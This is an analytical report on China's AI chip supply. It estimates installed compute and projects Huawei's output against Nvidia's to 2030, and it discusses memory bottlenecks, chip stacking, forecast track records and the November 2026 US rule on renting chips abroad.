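The rented chips' distance from China probably matters little for large training runs. Chips in one Malaysian data center exchange results with each other, so it makes little difference to the run whether its engineers sit in Johor or Beijing. ChinaTalk says delays over long distances probably make the chips unsuitable for such runs, but a reader's comment on its article suggests a more likely obstacle, Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad.

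The US government can cut off rented chips more easily than chips already in China. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an article by the investment firm Wing, reports that since May 31, 2026, companies with a Chinese parent have needed a US license to buy advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. The change affects new purchases, so it doesn't remove the capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate.

### An estimate from demand

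Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also written for ChinaTalk, reaches 2.8 million H100e by estimating demand instead of counting chips. It estimates that serving chatbots, businesses, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock. At 55 percent utilization, that requires about 431,000 H100e of installed chips.

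For training, Corvino starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raises the figure by half for suspected underreporting. Adding up the likely runs of large and small laboratories, failed experiments and government projects gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, each provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. The two parts add up to about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment:

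558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

ChinaTalk's two writers compared results only after finishing, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on an assumed utilization rate. Corvino chose 20 percent based on conversations and other people's estimates, not measurements. At 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. If 20 percent is the share of chips working at any moment, as Corvino defines it, then only the computing in use should be divided by it. That is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training, and dividing the sum by 20 percent gives a total of only about 1.4 million. The demand estimate is therefore more useful for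 showing what China's chips are used for than how many there are. It shows, for example, that 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e, while business use needs about 50,000.

### The official Chinese total

The National Data Administration's report on digital development put China's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. Xinhua's account of the report specifies FP16. An H100 delivers 0.989 PFLOPS in that format, so the official total is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. If the figure had been for 8-bit arithmetic, the total would have been 0.8 million.

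The official total is best compared with the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China, since a national total presumably leaves out chips rented abroad. Nobody outside the government knows whether officials count smuggled chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure would be about 1.4 million, so the official total falls between 1.4 and 1.8 million. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide were running at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter. The official count and ChinaTalk's estimate therefore agree reasonably well, and both make it unlikely that China had far more than 2 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025.

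China's official total has grown quickly:

- 788 EFLOPS (thousands of PFLOPS) in June 2025, according to Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*
- 1,882 in March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026)
- 2,185 in June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026)
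- 2,592 in September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*

If the September figure is still in FP16, it equals 2.6 million H100e, about 1.6 million more than a year earlier. Huawei probably supplied only about half of that increase. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100e, and three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would add 660,000 for the first nine months of that year. The rest would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers, imports and smuggling.

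The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which published these four figures, doesn't appear to have specified a number format, so a change in format could also explain some of the growth. Huawei's 750,000 950PRs would add about 375 EFLOPS to the total in FP16, 750 in FP8 and 1,500 in FP4. If officials used the highest figure on each chip's datasheet, they could report rapid growth from the same chips.

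### Other chipmakers on both sides

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is a poor way to compare China with the United States, because both countries have other chipmakers. In the last quarter of 2025, Google shipped 976,000 H100e of its own chips, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000, according to Voronoi. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Huawei's 132,000 was 4.5 percent of Nvidia's shipments but only 3 percent of the four American companies' combined total.

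Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which manages production of Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. That quarterly total is more than twice the computing power Huawei will make in the whole year.

China's other chipmakers have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker. ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million Huawei Ascends, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. It finds that nine other companies have sold about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to only 204,000 H100s.

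| Chinese chipmaker | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

Some of these counts stop in mid-2025, and the chips' speeds are uncertain. Published FP16 figures for Huawei's 910B alone range from 280 to 400 TFLOPS. The Cambricon count may be too high. Epoch AI calculates from the company's annual report that Cambricon sold about 25,000 AI accelerators in 2024 and about 110,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure excludes about 7,000 small chips for devices outside data centers.

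Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips for 2026 would add about 130,000 H100e if every chip were as fast as its current model. If the other eight smaller companies also sold as much computing power in 2026 as in all previous years combined, China's output that year would be about 1.2 million H100e, a third more than Huawei's alone.

AMD and Amazon would add 1.8 million H100e in a year at their late-2025 rates, and Google adds 3 million in the middle two quarters of 2026. With Nvidia's 23 million, the American total is about 28 million, excluding Google's other two quarters. China's output is then about 4 percent of America's. The usual comparison leaves out a good deal on both sides, but the omissions nearly cancel out.

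### Who designs, owns and uses the chips

The gap in installed chips is much smaller than the gap in output. Epoch AI finds that the five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share was about 14 million H100e, nearly eight times ChinaTalk's estimate for compute inside China. If Chinese companies rent a million H100e from them, the American companies have about 13 million left for other uses, less than five times the Chinese total including the rented chips.

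China narrows its compute gap with the United States by using chips it didn't make. Counting chips by designer classifies the H20s in Chinese data centers as American, and counting them by owner does the same for Oracle's cluster in Johor, even when ByteDance uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Subtracting its Chinese total from the world total and treating the rest as American therefore overstates the gap.

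The American total also includes a lot of computing unrelated to leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. China's 1.8 million is substantial by comparison, but no single Chinese laboratory has all of it. The three-company figure also excludes Google, which owned about 5 million, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

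These comparisons describe the end of 2025, and the American lead in the stock of compute is growing. Nvidia's output for 2026 is larger than all previous sales by the world's main AI chip designers combined. China's official total rose by 63 percent in the first nine months of the year, but the world total probably doubled.

### Scattered and idle chips

A national total is most misleading as a guide to training, because training needs many chips in one place. China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards at the end of 2025 and 52 by June 2026. If each of the 52 had exactly 10,000 910Cs, together they would hold about 400,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the official total for June. To hold half that total, they would need an average of about 28,000 910Cs per cluster.

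xAI's two Colossus data centers near Memphis had about 550,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 256,000-card cluster that Huawei is deploying would provide about 130,000 H100e if it used Ascend 950s. Epoch AI estimates that another Huawei site, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

China's chips also come from at least ten domestic designers, plus Nvidia and AMD, each with its own software. If a laboratory trained one model on a mixture of them, the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at every step.

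The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, says that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 cards with at least 1 EFLOPS of computing power. Smaller centers with around 100 PFLOPS, or about 130 Ascend 910Cs, can still run finished models or train small ones.

The government is trying to pool the scattered capacity. Its national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, but CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the platform can assign work to only 110,000 PFLOPS, or 7 percent of the official total for the end of 2025. Owners may still be using the remaining 93 percent themselves.

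Official figures suggest that idle capacity is a smaller problem than reports of empty western data centers imply. CCTV News reported national rack utilization of 71.4 percent for June 2026. If that rate applied to AI chips, about 1.6 million of the official 2.2 million H100e would be in use. But the rate covers all computing facilities, and a rack can count as used while its chips sit mostly idle. The state institute says load varies widely between AI centers, and that those led by local governments or state-owned companies in particular need to improve.

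For serving models, 1.6 million H100e is a reasonable estimate of the compute available inside China in mid-2026, though it understates decode capacity because of the H20s. A single large training run, however, usually has to fit in one cluster, and a cluster of 10,000 910Cs provides only 7,600 H100e.

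## Projections of Chinese compute to 2030

Huawei plans to make more chips each year and to double their speed with each generation until 2028. Nvidia is also increasing both, so Huawei could multiply its output and still be far behind, as McGuire and Epoch AI expect. Investment analysts are more optimistic about China, but most forecast sales or wafers rather than computing power.

### Chip numbers to 2027

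McGuire made two forecasts in December 2025. The middle case starts from the high end of public estimates of Huawei's production, and the aggressive case doubles that figure. McGuire assumes that Nvidia's production grows by 50 percent a year, and that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
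| Huawei, middle case (million chips) | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei, aggressive case (million chips) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia (million chips) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the aggressive case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share of computing power falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips get much faster while Huawei moves from the 910C to the slower 950. In the middle case, Huawei's share is 1 percent in 2027.

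McGuire also says that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output in 2027 even if it increased chip production a hundredfold by then. A hundred times the aggressive figure for 2025 is 80 million chips, or 20 times the aggressive figure for 2027. That would give Huawei about 40 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Matching Nvidia would take about 200 million chips.

Larger machines don't change these totals. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei has enough chips by 2027 for fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 full-size Atlas 950s, while Nvidia makes enough for almost 300,000 racks. A full-size Atlas 950 has only about 6.5 times the FP8 speed of one Rubin rack.

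### Memory supply to 2030

Epoch AI calculates how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. On this basis, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. Huawei's share would stay around 1 percent through 2028. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

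The 1 percent figure leaves out Huawei chips made with stockpiled or smuggled memory, as well as chips like the 950PR that don't need HBM. Chips that don't need HBM make up half of Huawei's estimated production in 2026. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published memory specifications through 2029 that the company will keep making them, but the 960PR, planned for 2027, may be one.

Smuggling could add to the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output, if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, it would cost more than $400 billion.

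Epoch AI's rough calculation for 2030 assumes that Chinese memory makers can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above another estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. This is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028 and half to three-quarters of Nvidia's estimated output in 2026, so Huawei would still be more than four years behind in annual production.

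The range depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 in 2030, and that the chip will have 16 PFLOPS of FP4 compute and 384 gigabytes of memory. On these assumptions, 12 to 18 million H100e would be about 3 to 4.5 million chips.

The supply of logic dies could also limit production by then. If each wafer yields 10 H100e, as estimated earlier for the Ascend 950, Huawei would need 100,000 to 150,000 logic wafers a month in 2030. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields and new factories could make up the difference, but Huawei would need them at the same time as the memory.

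Delays would lower all these figures, and CXMT is already behind schedule. By a rough interpolation, Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese memory would fall by nearly half if CXMT expanded HBM production a year later than Epoch AI's model assumes.

### From a memory gap to a speed gap

Epoch AI expresses Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power as its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in computing power per gigabyte. The table again counts only Chinese memory for Huawei.

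| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

Chinese memory makers close much of the gap in the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Nvidia offsets more than half of that progress by pairing each gigabyte with more processing power. More HBM would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it does now, unless its chips also became faster.

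Nvidia's ninefold lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory depends heavily on assumptions about its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 38 PFLOPS in FP4 and 256 gigabytes of memory, or about 150 TFLOPS per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960 will have 4 PFLOPS and 288 gigabytes, or about 14 TFLOPS per gigabyte. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. If Rubin Ultra had a terabyte and were twice as fast as Rubin, which is the top of Epoch AI's range, it would have about five times as much computing power per gigabyte as the Ascend 960. Nvidia's lead in total computing power would then be roughly 55-fold, and Huawei's share would be nearly 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

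Huawei could also put less memory on each chip. It would then need more logic dies for the same amount of memory, which could make SMIC's production the limit instead.

Memory bandwidth is a better guide than arithmetic speed to how well chips handle decode, the stage when a model generates its output. By bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made memory is projected to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, about three times its share by arithmetic speed.

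### Why other forecasts are more favorable

The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese chipmakers' production of AI chips to exceed Chinese demand in 2028. According to Aigazine, it forecasts that production will rise from $16 billion in 2025 to $91 billion in 2028, while Chinese demand rises from $37 billion to $88 billion. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, the forum user gotodistance reposted a press account with a supply figure of $19 billion for 2026 and a Bernstein forecast of shortages until 2028.

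This forecast can be right even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. At the September 2026 price of a 950DT, $91 billion would buy 2.4 million cards, or 1.2 million H100e. Spent on the cheaper 950PR, it would buy 3.9 million H100e. If performance per dollar doubled by 2028, the same sum would buy about 2.5 to 8 million H100e, still less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

China can meet its own demand at that level because its companies spend much less than American ones. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire attributes China's lower spending mainly to the shortage of chips. If that is right, demand would rise as more chips became available, and supply would take longer to catch up.

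Forecasts in dollars also rise when chips get more expensive. At September prices, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be worth about $28 billion, roughly 50% more than Bernstein forecast for all Chinese chipmakers. Huawei sold many of them for less earlier in the year, but some of its revenue growth still comes from higher prices rather than more computing power.

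Bernstein expects Chinese companies to overcome their shortages of both factory capacity and HBM, according to Zuhair's *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to ease much more slowly than Bernstein does.

Counting chips instead of computing power also makes China look stronger. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025. That is 36 percent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. In computing power, even the generous estimate of 1.2 million H100e for all Chinese chipmakers is about 5 percent of Nvidia's total.

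Goldman Sachs expects Chinese production of wafers at 7 nm and below to grow by 46 percent a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* adds that Goldman expects demand to grow by 17 percent a year. At these rates, supply would triple relative to demand between 2025 and 2030. If production started from the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025, it would reach about 300,000 a month in 2030, enough for Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. But the forecast covers logic wafers, so it doesn't show whether Huawei will have enough memory to go with them.

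Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about memory and puts CXMT one product generation behind SK Hynix. It expects CXMT to grow 20.6-fold in eleven quarters. That is close to Epoch AI's assumption of a 20-fold rise in CXMT's HBM wafers over three years, so the two disagree less about China's growth than their conclusions suggest. Futurum also identifies HBM as the limit on Huawei's production. But CXMT has been slower than Futurum expected.

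Electricity plays a much larger role in Bernstein's longer-range forecast. According to the news aggregator AllMind, Bernstein puts China's AI compute at about 15 percent of America's and thinks China could match the United States by 2035, or have more than three times as much if a power shortage holds back American growth. To reach parity in ten years, that ratio would have to grow about 21 percent a year. The forecast also requires Chinese chips to improve from a quarter of the efficiency of American ones to more than half. Cheap power could help China catch up in the 2030s, but only if Chinese factories produce far more chips than either Epoch AI or McGuire expects this decade.

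### LogicFolding

Huawei's Ascend 970 should be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process fits only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the 970 will need about 2,700 square millimeters of logic, compared with 800 in the 950.

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two or more stacked layers of silicon. Tiny copper pads join the layers directly, without the solder used in HBM. This technique, called hybrid bonding, allows many more connections in the same area. Some signals then travel a short distance between layers instead of along a wire across the chip, which saves time and power.

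Huawei is trying the method in phones first. It says folding part of its 2026 Kirin processor raised transistor density by 54 percent, cut power use by 41 percent and increased the top clock speed by 13 percent. Huawei measured the power saving at a lower clock speed and voltage, so customers can't get it and the higher top speed at the same time.

Huawei expects density in its phone chips to rise from 238 million transistors per square millimeter in 2026 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, a level it compares to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers of SMIC's current silicon could hold at most about 310 million, so reaching 400 million will require more layers, a denser layout or both. Even if Huawei succeeds, Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to use more power, cost more and have lower yields than a single layer made on a 1.4 nm process.

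For AI chips, stacking mainly addresses the gap in computing power per gigabyte. It puts more logic in the same package, but every extra layer uses wafer area, so SMIC would still have to make more wafers. Bernstein thinks this makes Huawei's plan good for SMIC's business. It also thinks stacking could eventually match the density of TSMC's 1.4 nm-class process without the extreme-ultraviolet machines China can't buy.

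Huawei also wants to stack memory directly on logic. A conventional chip exchanges data with its memory through connections along its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so the space for memory connections grows more slowly than the space for arithmetic circuits. Memory above or below the logic can connect across the die's entire surface.

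Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone processors because both layers have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate used earlier, about half of all pairs of phone dies would work, but only 12 percent of pairs the size of the Ascend 950's dies and about 1 percent of pairs near the maximum size. Testing dies and stacking only good ones would avoid much of this loss. But Epoch AI says LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond whole wafers, which leaves no chance to remove bad dies first. Stacking also concentrates heat in a smaller area, which is a bigger problem for an Ascend, which draws hundreds of watts, than for a phone processor, which draws perhaps 10.

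The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and export rules don't cover most of the machines for it. The Dutch firm Besi, which makes such machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in late 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. But stacks of three or more layers also need the copper-filling machines that the United States restricts.

The Ascend 990, the first to stack logic using LogicFolding, is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chip in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two layers of that silicon would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 137 million for the unstacked Ascends Huawei will be selling that year. LogicFolding therefore can't close the gap this decade. To catch up in the 2030s, Huawei will have to stack more layers than Nvidia or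 use its silicon better.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters often underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910s for 2025, which was also McGuire's middle case. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, close to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025. The match is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for much of its data.

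Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was less accurate. They expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million chips without more foreign HBM, and only 250,000 to 300,000 using Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs, so the forecast was wrong mainly because Huawei found a way to sell chips without HBM. Forecasts based on a limited supply of one component can be wrong if the product is redesigned.

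Forecasts of when Chinese chip supply will catch up with demand have also moved later. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025) suggested that the market could move from shortage to oversupply by 2027. By December 2025, Bernstein expected this in 2028, and Huawei's Eric Xu now puts the date for China at around 2029 or somewhat later. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* reports that the gap between supply and demand is still widening. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. The government could add to that demand. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft government plan to use 80 percent domestic chips, on a 2028 timeline that Chinese chip production may not be able to meet.

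Forecasts of China's AI chip imports have been much too high. Erich Grunewald expected Nvidia's H200 to supply about 60 percent of China's AI chip purchases in 2026, and McGuire modeled exports of 3 million H200s that year. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing held back most of the imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong lacks the power to run the chips stuck there.

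An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. If Chinese chipmakers produce 1.2 million H100e in 2026, China would need to import 1.8 million H200s for imports to make up 60 percent of the combined total. Importing 200,000 would give a share of 14 percent, and even the entire Hong Kong stock would bring it to only a third. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026. Bernstein's forecast of an 8 percent share for Nvidia, reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), came much closer than Grunewald's.

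Bernstein had made a similar mistake about imports in a 2025 note on Chinese supply and demand. It assumed that Nvidia would recover about $10.5 billion of lost H20 sales that year and start shipping a Blackwell chip made for China in September. The Chinese government then refused to allow H20 imports, and Trump declined to approve the Blackwell chip.

Imports remain the hardest part to predict because either government can stop them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, twice the number of Ascend chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. If both governments allow those imports, forecasts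 that assume few imports could also be wrong.

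## What buyers and sellers of chips in China do

If Huawei's clusters were as good as Nvidia's for most purposes, Chinese companies with access to both would often choose Huawei's, and losing Nvidia would hardly change their plans. They rarely have a free choice, because the US government limits what Nvidia may sell and the Chinese government limits what companies may import. But in November 2026 the US government moved to cut off much of the Nvidia computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and their reactions show how far they think domestic chips can replace it.

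### Sold-out chips

Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that the company ships every chip it can make. Huawei put off selling its chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. A few weeks before Xu's statement, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C was sold out but that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200.

Sellers can gain from talk of a shortage because it makes customers order early and pay more. The rise in Ascend prices during 2026 is evidence of a real shortage, though more expensive memory explains part of the increase. The 910C would probably have sold out even with modest demand, because it depends on a stockpile of foreign memory that Huawei can't easily refill.

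Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI processors to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The 2026 figure works out to $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, which is less than the September price of even the cheap 950PR. The forecast came before the latest price increases, so it may be too low. Huawei may also be giving large customers discounts, keeping chips for its own cloud or making fewer than Epoch AI expects.

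The same article attributes much of the demand to DeepSeek V4, which ran well on Ascend from its first day. The 950PR's price reportedly rose about 20 percent as a result. This is some of the better evidence that buyers care about quality, because better software made the same chip more attractive. But Nvidia's H200 wasn't reaching China at the time, so V4 may mainly have persuaded customers to choose Huawei over other Chinese chipmakers.

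Huawei can't respond quickly to new orders. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC started in late November 2026 would become a usable chip in July 2027.

### An overseas service during a shortage

Huawei began renting out Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on November 30, 2026, two months after it opened the service in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The expansion seems odd because Huawei can't meet demand in China.

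The two facts are compatible if the service is small. Huawei's first 950DT cluster for foreign customers could contain at most 4,000 cards, a little over 1 percent of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. A few such clusters would hardly affect supply in China, and they would give Huawei foreign customers it could point to when selling to others. Renting out computing time is also a smaller commitment than selling chips, because Huawei keeps the hardware. Huawei announced the timetable in September, so the launch was not a response to the November rules.

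The launch would be evidence against a shortage if Huawei sent a large share of its chips abroad while Chinese customers were waiting, but TechNode does not report the number of chips. Foreign customers will now be able to check Huawei's claim, reported by TechNode, that the service can keep a training job running for 40 days and restart it within 10 minutes of a failure.

### What companies buy when they can

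Chinese companies ordered Nvidia's H200 as soon as Washington allowed it, although Nvidia's newer chips are much faster. The orders then stalled because the US and Chinese governments set conditions that no buyer could meet at once. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials required customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Some H200s got through later in the year, but most were still stuck in Hong Kong in early November.

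At ChinaTalk's server price, an H200 costs about $57,000 per PFLOPS in FP16, compared with $27,000 for a CloudMatrix. Customers who paid that price either valued each PFLOPS from an H200 about twice as much as one from a 910C, or needed computing power so badly that they took whatever was available. Only the first explanation concerns the chips' quality, and orders placed during a shortage don't show which is right. Smugglers' prices are ambiguous for the same reason, and they also include payment for the risk.

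Renting chips abroad was closer to a free choice, because Beijing's import restrictions didn't apply to chips in Malaysia and US rules allowed the practice. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). ChinaTalk's estimate works out at 37 percent. The Information reported that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3 (summarized in Parekh, 2026, *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*).

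Companies with both kinds of chips have mostly trained models on Nvidia's and served them on Huawei's Ascend chips. This fits the measurements, in which the Ascend 910C came much closer to Nvidia's chips in serving than in training. But rules about location would produce the same pattern. If the best Nvidia chips are abroad and user data has to stay in China, a company will train abroad and serve at home whatever it thinks of Huawei's chips.

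### The November 2026 rules

On November 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

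The rule works mainly by restricting the sale of hardware. A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, this gives

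1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so about 760 H100s reach the limit. A B200 scores 36,000 in FP4, so about 330 of them, fewer than five NVL72 racks, are enough.

A cluster just under the limit can serve models and run small training jobs. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, a fifth of what Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster among several buildings, because the rule counts data centers together if they are linked to share work.

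Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. The rule's effect depends on how many licenses the US government grants and how strictly it enforces the deadline. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States enforces the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

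The rule increases demand for Chinese chips but also reduces the supply of some of them, because another part of it makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers without individual licenses. TSMC has suspended some of their orders and is steering the designers toward much older 28 and 40 nm processes, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Designers who lose TSMC will have to compete for capacity at SMIC, which Kok and colleagues say is already 98 percent full.

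### How Chinese companies responded

Tencent expects little trouble running finished models but some trouble training new ones. On its November 18 earnings call, its strategy chief said that its cloud business mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Because Lau had good reason to reassure investors, his statement about slower training is more credible than the strategy chief's statement about running models.

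Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering shifting as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to sources cited by AsiaOne. Half of the 30 billion yuan would buy 60,000 Ascend 950DTs at September prices, nearly a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The same money would buy about four times as much 8-bit computing power in Nvidia B300s, at the price Epoch AI assumes.

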